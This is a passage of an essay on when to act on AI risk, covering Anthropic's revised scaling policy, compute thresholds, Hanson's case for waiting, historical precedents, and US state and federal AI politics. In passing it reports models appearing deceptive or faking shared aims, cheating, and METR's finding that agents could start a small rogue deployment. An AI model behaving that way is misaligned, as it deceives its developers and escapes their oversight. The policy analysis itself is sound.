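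Such a commitment is attractive because people can agree on it without agreeing on when the capability will arrive. Someone who expects the capability next year expects safeguards then, while someone who thinks it is decades away expects to pay for little more than some tests.

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023 and promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them.

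On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The company argued that if it stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. It kept its existing safeguards but turned stronger ones, such as protection against theft by governments, into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised regular reports on the risks of its models and a public list of non-binding safety goals.

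Karnofsky, who had helped to invent these policies and by then worked at Anthropic, led the change. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that the company had become much better at stopping users from tricking its models into helping with chemical and biological weapons, and he doubts that it would have done so without the policy. He says the target was difficult but achievable, and it gave staff in many departments a reason to cooperate.

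The requirements for more capable models had the opposite effect. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect a model against the strongest state attackers within about two years without a pause or something close to it. Declaring that a model had reached the capability threshold could therefore have badly damaged Anthropic, and he felt enormous pressure to conclude that it hadn't. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions, though he is not a neutral judge.

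Karnofsky also found that the new evidence did not settle the matter. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He calls this the "grey zone" and expects AI companies to be in it for a long time. An if-then commitment depends on people being able to agree when its condition has been met, and in this case there was no point at which they could.

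Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticises the change as a matter of trust, since Anthropic had abandoned a commitment not to proceed when it would be dangerous. In a discussion of Karnofsky's post, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees insisting that this policy, unlike the company's vaguer promises, was an explicit commitment. The policy had always contained an escape clause in case competitors were reckless, but Williams and Freund agree that the company let people believe the promise was firmer than it was. They still think admitting the limits is better than leaving in place a promise nobody would honour.

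*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* generalizes the problem. In 2020, a cautious person might have written that developers should pause if an AI system appeared deceptive or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done this or come close, and development has continued. People seem to change what they count as alarming as they get used to each new system.

By late 2026, companies had kept commitments that were practical to keep even if other companies didn't, but the best-known promise to stop was no longer in force. One of Anthropic's thresholds is AI that can fit two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. METR's November estimate for Anthropic was a speed-up of about that size, though against a later baseline. Under the new policy, a company that reaches this threshold has to pursue its published safety goals, but it doesn't have to pause.

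The same method is more likely to work for a donor, because she doesn't lose market share by keeping her commitment. She could write down today that she will give away all of the $6 million she is keeping if two named evaluators report that AI has doubled the pace of research at a second company, and by the end of 2029 regardless. The trigger should be something other people report, so that she can't reinterpret it. The deadline is there in case the evidence stays inconclusive.

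### Thresholds based on training compute

Lawmakers who wanted to regulate the most powerful models had to define them before anyone knew which models would be dangerous. They used training compute as the measure, meaning the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models above 10^26, and California's SB 53, passed in 2025, uses the same threshold.

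The choice rested on several assumptions. More training compute meant a more capable model, most of the compute went into one long initial training run, and only a few rich companies could afford it. A developer could also work out the total in advance, so the law could apply before the model existed. The usual approximation is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. These assumptions were reasonable in 2023. Outside estimates put GPT-4, then the leading model, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, and very few others were as large.

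Thresholds based on training compute soon became less reliable. At the end of 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training took an estimated 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the EU's threshold, yet DeepSeek reported results comparable to those of leading American models. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements since January 2025 had come increasingly from refining models after their initial training and from letting them use more computing power when answering. The thresholds don't count the computing power used for answering. Bengio and colleagues also found that larger initial training runs still help, so the thresholds remain a rough guide to which models deserve a closer look.

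The three rules differ in how easy they are to correct. The European Commission can change the EU threshold without new legislation, although the European Parliament and the member states can object. The Commission can also apply the rule to a model below the threshold, and a company whose model is above it can argue that the model is not risky. California's law counts computing power used in later fine-tuning. It also requires a state agency to recommend updated definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

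Biden's order was the easiest to change, since it let the Commerce Department redefine the threshold. It was also the easiest to remove, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Collingridge's advice is incomplete here, because a rule that is easy to correct may also be easy to abolish. Each revision also gives companies another chance to lobby. The EU's arrangement seems the best of the three, since officials can change the threshold while the duty to manage the risk stays in the law.

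### The sceptics who advised waiting

Some people thought it was too early even for a start that could be corrected later. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, compared the debate about existential risk to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920", when engineers could not have made a turbojet safe because no one had designed one. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* quotes his remark.

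The economist Robin Hanson extended this argument in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), saying that people would know more later, that money saved would grow, and that most problems appear in concrete form before they become unmanageable. He compared trying to build a field of AI safety so early to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war, and thought a field was worth building only shortly before people needed it.

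In a 2019 discussion of the post *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, Hanson wrote that the temptation to wait "should be strong" if resources and knowledge would both grow. But he wanted a few people to track the problem and warn everyone else. He made an exception for a "foom", in which a single AI improves so fast that it overwhelms everyone with little warning. If that were likely, all useful work would have to be done beforehand.

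Of Hanson's premises, the one that human-level AI is far off has fared worst. In 2019 he put it at least a century away, and perhaps several. In the same discussion he called Christiano's estimates of a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within 10 years and a 35% chance within 20 "crazy extreme", and said he would happily bet against them. Neither date has arrived, so he hasn't been proved wrong. But Ord's median for transformative AI is now 2038, and many forecasters expect it sooner. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that useful AI agents were a decade away, then completely reversed his view two months later.

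Hanson's advice about fields depends on that century-long timeline. AI governance took about ten years to become a field with hundreds of practitioners. Governments want their help now, so by Hanson's own test, 2016 was about the right time to start. It would have been far too early if governments had not needed them until 2120.

Hanson (2022), in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, was more accurate about how AI would progress. He expected competing companies to offer systems of similar ability that improved step by step, and so far they have. He inferred that people could deal with most problems as they appeared, but that doesn't follow if the steps come quickly. The 2019 post had also listed reasons for urgency that don't depend on foom. For example, making an AI share human values may cost so much that safer systems never catch up once others are in use, and AI's control of the economy could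 grow slowly on the timescale of AI systems but quickly on ours.

Warning signs did come first, as Hanson predicted. In 2022 he wrote that no current system seemed remotely inclined to mount a coup. METR's finding in 2026 that AI agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment is the kind of concrete evidence he advised people to wait for, so anyone who followed his advice in good faith should now be spending. The weak point in his plan is that people must recognise a warning and move resources quickly, and the history of if-then commitments suggests they do so when it requires little sacrifice.

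Hanson also claimed that solving a problem depends mostly on total resources, not on time. One reader replied that in software, output grows roughly as time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. By that rule (using base 10), ten programmers working for ten years produce 10 units, while a thousand working for one year produce 3, despite doing ten times as much work. The reader allowed an exception for problems that a single breakthrough would solve, where a hundred separate teams have many more chances than one. AI labour has made a late push more practical than it was in 2019, at least for work a computer can score. Another reply was that saving for later makes little sense for researchers or funders. Researchers who stay out of the field now don't add to the number of researchers later, and a funder's savings would add to money that is already hard to turn into qualified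 researchers.

Hanson still opposes a pause. In *This Time Is Always Different*, he argues that societies which blocked big changes have usually suffered for it. He would rely instead on modest legal liability for the worst cases and insurance against job losses. Liability deters a company only from harm it would survive to pay for, so it does little to prevent a takeover. His better argument is that most of what people learn about AI comes from experience with it, so they would learn little during a pause. A donor who only holds her money would also learn little. If she wants to know by 2028 which safety methods work, someone has to try them in 2027, and part of her first $4 million should pay for that.

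## How positions harden, and what earlier issues show

In the example of plans A and B, waiting became the worse choice when the risk of losing the chance and the cost of starting late were both slightly higher. For an advocate, much of that risk comes from companies, parties and voters, who may take opposing positions before she knows which law to ask for. Social scientists have described several ways this happens, and most have signs she can look for while she still has time to act.

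### Organised industries

Companies that profit from the existing rules usually organise before the people who would gain from new ones. *Collective Action* (Olson, 2008) explains that a lobbying victory benefits everyone in a group, including those who did nothing to win it. If two equal firms would share a tax loophole, each gets half the benefit of its own lobbying, which may be reason enough to lobby. That share falls to a tenth with ten firms and a millionth with a million people, so almost nobody in a group that large lobbies.

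Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies 200 million dollars each and be worth 10 dollars to each of 200 million people. The public would gain twice what the companies would lose, but each company would have far more at stake than each citizen, and so more reason to organise. Large groups do sometimes organise, usually by giving members something that outsiders can't get. American farm organisations, for example, collect much of their dues through the cooperatives and insurance companies that farmers use anyway.

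Olson thought that interest groups usually take a long time to organise, so advocates may meet little opposition while an industry is young. They have less time with AI, because a few large companies lead the field and industry money is already entering elections. One sign of organised opposition is a trade association or political fund with permanent staff and regular contributions. Its staff are employed to keep opposing bills, whereas a company that objects to one bill may accept the next.

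### Choices that become expensive to reverse

An early lead can also decide a contest between technologies. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone moves to it, and paying a few drivers to switch back would not change the outcome.

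He then models two technologies, A and B, which improve as more people adopt them. Some buyers naturally prefer A, by an amount d, and the rest prefer B. Each earlier adopter adds r to a technology's value. If n_A and n_B people have adopted the two so far, the buyers who prefer A will choose it only while

d > r × (n_B − n_A)

With d at 10 and r at 1, B takes the whole market once its lead passes 10, because even buyers who prefer A choose B. Winning them back takes a subsidy of just over 5 when the lead is 15, and just over 50 when it is 60. Arthur (1989) adds in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that the winner need not be the more efficient technology.

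Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, argues that politics is especially prone to this. People can't opt out of a law the way they can leave a bad employer. They learn skills and build organisations around the existing rules, so changing those rules becomes more disruptive for them over time. Those who gain authority can use it to strengthen their position, and many political institutions are designed to make change difficult.

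Pierson illustrates the process with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The early draws largely determine the final mix. If an advocate for red adds one red ball at the start, she raises red's expected final share from 50% to 67%. If she waits until there are 50 balls of each colour, she has to add 50 red balls to raise the expected share as much. But the late effort is more reliable, because red still ends up in the minority a quarter of the time after one early ball and almost never after 50 late ones.

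The economists Liebowitz and Margolis object that investors who can see a better long-run option will usually pay to bring it about, so avoidable mistakes of this kind should be rare. Pierson replies that nobody can patent a better institution or raise venture capital for it. But he concedes that knowing early choices can become fixed is of little use to policymakers who can't tell in advance which ones will.

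An advocate can at least check whether a small fine or subsidy would still make some companies change their behaviour. If it would, the choice is still open. The choice is closing if companies have made large investments that pay off only under the current rules.

### Party cues and first framings

Few voters have a settled view of a new technical issue, and many adopt the view of politicians they trust. In an essay for Gallup (2008), the sociologist Riley Dunlap argued that a conservative campaign against climate advocates, especially Al Gore, had helped make Republican leaders sceptical of global warming, and that ordinary Republicans had then followed them.

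Polarization can be measured by the gap between the parties on a poll question that keeps the same wording from year to year. It can also be measured by votes in Congress, where the gap should widen earlier than in polls if voters follow their leaders. *Data shows increasing political polarization on climate change* (2016) describes work by Dunlap, Aaron McCright and Jerrod Yarosh that found a growing party gap in both polls and votes.

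The first description of a problem can also limit the later debate. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in 1960 that defining the alternatives is the greatest form of political power. If the first AI laws deal with consumer protection, consumer committees and agencies will take up the subject, and a proposal about loss of control may seem to belong somewhere else.

First framings seem less likely to stick in voters' minds. In experiments published in 2010, Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that most people who heard competing messages days or weeks apart gave more weight to the later one. First framings probably last mainly through institutions, so it makes sense to check which agency has responsibility and which harms its rules define.

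In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill, who later argued for saving money until the AI transition, compares society to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools. He describes a historical pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity". In Patel's interview *Will MacAskill*, he said that institutions go through a plastic period as they form, and gave the example of the US Constitution, which was written in about four months. Americans ratified ten amendments together in 1791 but have ratified only one since 1971. The rate at which people still amend a rule is therefore a rough sign of how rigid it has become.

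Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, calls these claims contentious, and MacAskill gives examples that complicate them. He told Patel that moral change can be much faster today than in the past, as with gay rights, although attitudes to homosexuality were long-standing. An advocate who acts early may also lock in the wrong rule. MacAskill pointed out that locking in the right to own slaves would have been horrible.

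### American climate policy

In June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told a US Senate committee that global warming had begun. That summer George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". As president he signed the United Nations climate treaty in 1992, and the Senate approved it the same year. The treaty set no binding limits on emissions.

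Oil, coal, car and electricity companies formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 and lobbied against binding emissions limits for more than a decade. McCright and Dunlap (2011) cite research showing industry associations, conservative think tanks and Republican politicians on one side, and environmental groups and Democratic policymakers on the other. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any treaty that set limits for rich countries only or would seriously harm the American economy. The Kyoto Protocol, which countries agreed that December, set no limits for developing countries, and President Clinton never asked the Senate to approve it.

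Voters had barely divided by then. The table combines Gallup polls from *GOP vs. Dems* (Begley, Sightline Institute, 2008) and Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*, which reports a March 2026 survey.

| Belief | Party | 1997 | 2008 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The effects of warming have begun | Democrats | 52% | 76% | 82% |
| | Republicans | 48% | 42% | 28% |
| The news exaggerates warming | Democrats | 23% | 18% | 3% |
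| | Republicans | 34% | 59% | 71% |

On the first question, the gap grew from 4 points to 34 and then to 54. The widening gap was a late sign of hardening, because the industry had organised eight years before the 1997 poll and the Senate rejected a Kyoto-style treaty that year. An advocate who watched only the polls would have thought the issue was still open.

By 2008 the partisan divide over climate change was hard to reverse. The Society Pages' *Are Warming Temperatures a Scientific Consensus or Hoax* (2016) says that John McCain and Barack Obama had nearly identical climate positions in that year's election, and that most Republican politicians then supported climate policy. That is hard to reconcile with Dunlap's account of sceptical party leaders. Dunlap wondered then whether McCain's greener stance would influence Republican voters, but their belief in warming fell further over the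 next few years. One candidate's support evidently wasn't enough to close the divide, and neither was education. In polls from 2001 to 2010, a college degree was often associated with less belief in the scientific consensus among Republicans and more among Democrats.

The parties are also far apart on what the government should do about climate change. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans want the federal government to do more, and that the gap has been at least 51 points throughout a decade of polling. Pew Research Center (2026), which ran the survey, found that younger Republicans are more likely than older ones to blame human activity for climate change, though still far less likely than Democrats of any age.

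General party conflict may explain much of this. *A Cooling Climate for Change* (2013) used Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found that concern about other environmental problems followed similar party patterns. The early treaty didn't prevent the split, and if the parties were moving apart on the environment as a whole, a stronger climate law in 1990 might have become a partisan target anyway.

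Climate advocates did later benefit from organisations they had built early. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* credits such groups with many of the well-designed provisions in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which put hundreds of billions of dollars into clean energy. But no Republican in Congress voted for that law, and after President Trump returned to office in 2025, his administration quickly reversed Biden-era and older climate policies, according to Insurance Journal.

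### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would damage the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. These gases were used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, and their manufacturers disputed the theory. The United States still banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, when other propellants were already available and often cheaper.

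CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration and their other uses. DuPont, the largest producer, looked for substitutes in the 1970s but cut back the search around 1980, when the threat of further regulation receded. In 1980, American producers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to lobby against new limits, so the industry's position had hardened under the first test.

It changed sides in 1986. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica the year before, though nobody had yet proved that CFCs caused it. American companies also expected new rules at home. In 1977 Congress had told the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate any substance it could reasonably expect to endanger people by damaging the ozone layer. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the agency under that clause in 1984 and won a deadline for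 a decision.

If the United States was going to restrict CFCs anyway, American producers preferred a treaty that also bound their European competitors. DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The substitutes would cost several times as much as CFCs, so customers had no reason to buy them without a law, but a company with a head start could expect to do well once CFCs were restricted.

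On 16 September 1987, thirteen years after the warning, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. DuPont promised in 1988 to stop making them, and in 1990 governments agreed on a complete phase-out. Early action did not stop the producers from organising, but the 1977 clause gave campaigners a legal tool they could use once the evidence improved.

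### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that someone might accidentally create bacteria that resisted antibiotics or carried genes from tumour viruses. Researchers generally complied.

About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to keep postponing the riskiest experiments and to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the danger, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into guidelines in June 1976 and began to relax them within three years, as experience suggested the risks were lower than people had feared.

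The scientists acted before there was an industry to oppose them. Genentech, the first major company to use the technique, was founded in 1976. The pause was also short, and precautions let most researchers continue their work. The feared accidents never happened, but nobody can tell whether the rules prevented them or were unnecessary.

Asilomar's organisers limited the meeting to laboratory safety and set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. The guidelines bound only researchers with federal funding, so companies followed them voluntarily. In 1977 and 1978, Congress considered several bills that would have covered everyone, but scientists lobbied against them and none passed.

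The agreement also didn't settle later disputes. When genetically modified crops reached the market in the 1990s, opponents objected to their effects on food, farming and corporate power. The earlier framing had worked well for laboratories but barely addressed these concerns. The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004.

### Tobacco

British and American studies linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950. In January 1954, the American cigarette companies published a joint statement in hundreds of newspapers, questioning the evidence and promising to fund research. For decades afterwards, they ran an organised campaign to cast doubt on the link.

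The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men, and Congress required a warning on cigarette packets the following year. The same law barred states from requiring stronger warnings, and companies later cited the label in court as proof that smokers had known the risk. The first law was thus partly a victory for the industry, which gives advocates reason to question the argument that a weak early law is better than none.

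The tobacco industry's opponents eventually won in several ways. Congress banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from 1971. Research on second-hand smoke turned an argument about smokers' choices into one about harm to other people, and many cities banned smoking in workplaces. State governments sued to recover medical costs, and the lawsuits made damaging company documents public. In 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about 206 billion dollars over 25 years. In 2009 Congress finally gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco.

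The share of American adults who smoke fell from 42% in 1965 to about 21% in 2009 and about 11% in 2023. A movement can therefore overcome hardened opposition, and the anti-smoking movement did so even though it had no cheap and satisfying substitute to offer smokers for most of that time.

The delay did great harm. A 2014 study in the medical journal JAMA estimated that smoking caused 17.7 million early deaths in the United States between 1964 and 2012, and that tobacco control prevented another 8 million. If stronger measures in the 1950s and 1960s had prevented even a tenth of the 17.7 million deaths, they would have saved about 1.8 million people. Late reforms were still worthwhile because smoking kills gradually and each year's reforms protect those who are still alive. After an AI takeover, late reforms could not make up for a delay in this way.

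### A search for closer precedents

These four cases are famous partly because of how they turned out, which makes them a poor sample of early warnings. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked more widely for people who had acted a decade or more before a severe and novel threat, without broad scientific support or much feedback on whether their efforts were working. Its researcher, Rick Korzekwa, spent about 30 minutes on each of 20 leads and scored them from 0 to 10. For comparison, Leo Szilárd, a physicist who tried in the 1930s to keep research on nuclear chain reactions secret, scored 7.24.

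None of the leads clearly matched Szilárd, although six seemed worth further study. Early efforts against antibiotic resistance, which Alexander Fleming had warned about in his 1945 Nobel lecture, scored highest at 7.11. The average was 5.6, and Asilomar, which Korzekwa included for comparison, scored 5.7. He classed Asilomar as a response to a threat that could have struck immediately.

The scores are rough, and for more than half of the cases the upper estimate was above Szilárd's score. Two criteria, how early people acted and how little feedback they had, make up about two-thirds of the weighting. Korzekwa was measuring how closely each case resembled work on AI risk, so the scores don't show whether early action tends to succeed. The chemist Clair Patterson's campaign against leaded petrol scored only 3.74 because he was responding to existing harm and his main obstacles were political,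 but those same features make the case more relevant to how positions harden.

Korzekwa's more useful finding was that people had learned from some feedback even in cases where he had expected almost none. Swiss planners, for example, studied other countries' wars before fortifying the Alps. He couldn't tell whether AI would be similar or a rare exception. Developers have since had plenty of feedback on small failures such as cheating and deception, but people can't safely learn from an AI takeover.

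### Timing and substitutes

The ozone case allows a rough test of whether timing or a cheap substitute matters more, because the same warning applied to every use of CFCs.

| Case | Warning | First major limits | Alternative at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC spray cans, US | 1974 | 1978 | Cheap propellants |
| Other uses of CFCs | 1974 | 1987 treaty | Costlier chemicals, about five years away |
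| Recombinant DNA, US | 1974 | 1976 guidelines | Safer ways to do most experiments |
| Cigarettes, US | 1950 | 1971 broadcast advertising ban | None that satisfied most smokers |
| Greenhouse gases, US | 1988 | No law capping national emissions | Expensive until the 2010s |

The United States acted on CFCs in spray cans nine years before the treaty on their other uses. The most obvious difference was that spray cans had a cheap alternative propellant. But a cheap alternative wasn't always enough. European companies could buy the same propellants, yet in 1980 the European Community asked for only a 30% cut in the use of CFCs in spray cans.

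Across the four cases, the availability of an acceptable substitute seems to explain the outcomes better than timing does. In none of them did early campaigners win a costly and lasting limit on an established industry that had no good alternative. Tobacco is the main exception to the importance of substitutes, and that fight took decades. Four cases support only a tentative judgement, particularly since they also differ in how visible the harm was and how many companies had to agree.

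Substitutes don't necessarily change people's minds, though. Second Thoughts estimates that solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as they did in 2023. Most of that fall in price came before the latest poll, yet the partisan gap on warming kept growing. Cheap clean energy lets people cut emissions without agreeing about the climate, which is why Texas, which has a Republican government, generates more wind power than any other state.

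The two explanations also overlap. DuPont slowed its search for substitutes when the threat of regulation receded and resumed it when the threat returned. So even if early pressure fails to produce a law, it can help create the alternative that makes a later law acceptable.

Second Thoughts doubts that AI will follow the same course, since safe systems are unlikely to become cheaper than unsafe ones, and suggests that limits on nuclear weapons may be a better model. That is probably right about a pause, because a company that wants to keep building would have nothing to switch to, but it is too pessimistic about some other measures. Training on human feedback made chatbots easier to sell as well as to control, and a monitoring tool that uses 1% of a company's computing budget would meet much less resistance than one that uses 30%. A donor who pays for work to reduce that share would be funding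 the AI equivalent of DuPont's research, and would have a reason to start before the politics are favourable.

In the meantime, the advocate could ask for a law that requires a regulator to act on specified evidence and lets other people sue if it doesn't. The 1977 clause placed little burden on the chemical industry when Congress passed it, but it gave outsiders a way to force a decision seven years later. Such a law would also be harder to abandon than Anthropic's promise to pause, which the company could drop because it was voluntary.

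## AI politics in the United States and Europe, 2023 to 2026

AI is a current test of whether advocates who act late find that positions have already hardened. In October 2025 Ball and Leicht warned safety advocates that industry money and competing concerns would soon weaken their bargaining position. If Ball and Leicht were right, advocates should have won less after the industry organised than before. In the American states advocates won more, although the new laws were weaker than the one they first sought.

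### Before the industry organised

In May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models. Senators from both parties were receptive. By September, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley had published a plan for a licensing body, and Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was holding closed forums with company heads and their critics. On 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report on their largest models. Congress passed no law on the safety of powerful models, even though hardly anyone had yet spent election money on AI.

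California state senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047 covered AI models that cost more than 100 million dollars to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors every year from 2026. The state could also have sued developers over catastrophic harm. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House, opposed the bill, while Anthropic gave an amended version tentative support. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that Newsom thought the bill too broad and feared it would stifle innovation.

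The dispute didn't follow party lines. A Democratic governor vetoed a Democrat's bill that Elon Musk had supported. The bill was the first serious attempt to bind developers, and it met strong opposition at once, a year before the industry had a political fund to oppose regulation. Companies with lobbyists in the state capital can reach a governor without such a fund.

### Three state laws

In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched the super PAC Leading the Future with more than 100 million dollars to promote a single, light set of national rules for AI. A super PAC is a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the super PAC was a direct response to Anthropic's support for state bills.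 The order of events fits his account, though he represents the industry.

Three states then passed safety laws within a year. Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315 in July 2026.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
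|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audits | From 2026 | None | None | From 2028 |
| Largest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of training compute | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Organised opposition won concessions on the New York law. The legislature had passed fines of up to 10 million dollars for a first violation, but Hochul insisted on changes before signing. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that the changes weakened the reporting duties and penalties and brought the law closer to California's. Leading the Future then supported the final version.

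Illinois, the last of the three, went furthest. Its law requires outside audits, as SB 1047 would have, and NBC 5 Chicago's *New Illinois law aims to prevent AI catastrophes before they happen* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier, and its president was funding a campaign against strict rules, so the company's position was more flexible than his donations suggest. The fines are still far smaller than those in the vetoed bill. Under SB 1047, a developer that had spent $1 billion on computing power for a model could have owed $100 million for a first violation that caused serious harm.

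Democrats control the government in all three states. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a similar law, and a House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, and the bill then did not pass the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Four months later Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote. He plans to bring the bill back next session. Republican voters in his district evidently didn't mind his stand on AI, so the obstacle in Utah was the national party leadership.

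### The fight over federal preemption

The industry's main aim in Washington has been *federal preemption*, in which a federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. Supporters tried again that autumn and failed. On 11 December President Trump signed an order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws.

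An executive order can't repeal a state law, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has repeatedly argued, but pressure can still lead a state to weaken its own law. Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 on AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued, and on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a weaker replacement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's criticism that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

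In Congress, meanwhile, proposals to override state AI laws became more favorable to the states. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan that would have overridden state laws for three years. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. That month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze.

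The two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It would stop states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the state safety laws. On 19 November, two weeks after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan published an outline that would instead make the federal rules a minimum, leaving stricter state laws in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes this as one of a series of setbacks for the industry, along with a broad Connecticut law that the governor signed despite the trade group's request for a veto.

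Advocates who rejected the June draft have therefore been offered better terms, which counts against the advice to settle quickly, but they still have no federal law. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Her new version would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build their successors.

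Losing Republican support could keep AI bills from becoming law. From January, Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. They need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. If Trump vetoes a bill, they need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override him. More than two dozen House members have joined a new caucus on AI safety, and one of its three chairs is a Republican.

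The White House has also softened a little. In September 2026, six technology executives signed a voluntary accord there, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. They agreed to monitor what their models can do, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor and give a board committee oversight. The Utah bill that the White House had called unfixable in February did not require audits. The accord is not enforceable, but its text allows for its measures to become law later.

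### The money and the Bores primary

According to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit, Leading the Future spent at least 54 million dollars on the 2026 midterm elections, and 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed won, with two of its races still uncalled. Public First, a rival network that wants stricter rules and has received money from Anthropic and Dario Amodei, says it spent more than 63 million dollars. Ten of its 17 candidates won.

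The win rates, 85% and 59%, are weak evidence of which side persuaded more voters. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, some with hardly any record on AI, and spent about $1.1 million per candidate. Public First backed a smaller and riskier group and spent about $3.7 million on each. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both networks had largely stopped supporting candidates directly by the general election. Most of their money had gone into primaries, where each party chooses its candidate.

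The largest direct contest was the June Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against its main target, Alex Bores, who had led work on the RAISE Act in the state assembly. Bloomberg put Public First's spending for him at $15 million, while Rogelberg gives $19 million for the pro-safety super PACs as a group. Rogelberg's figure may be higher partly because it counts more than one network.

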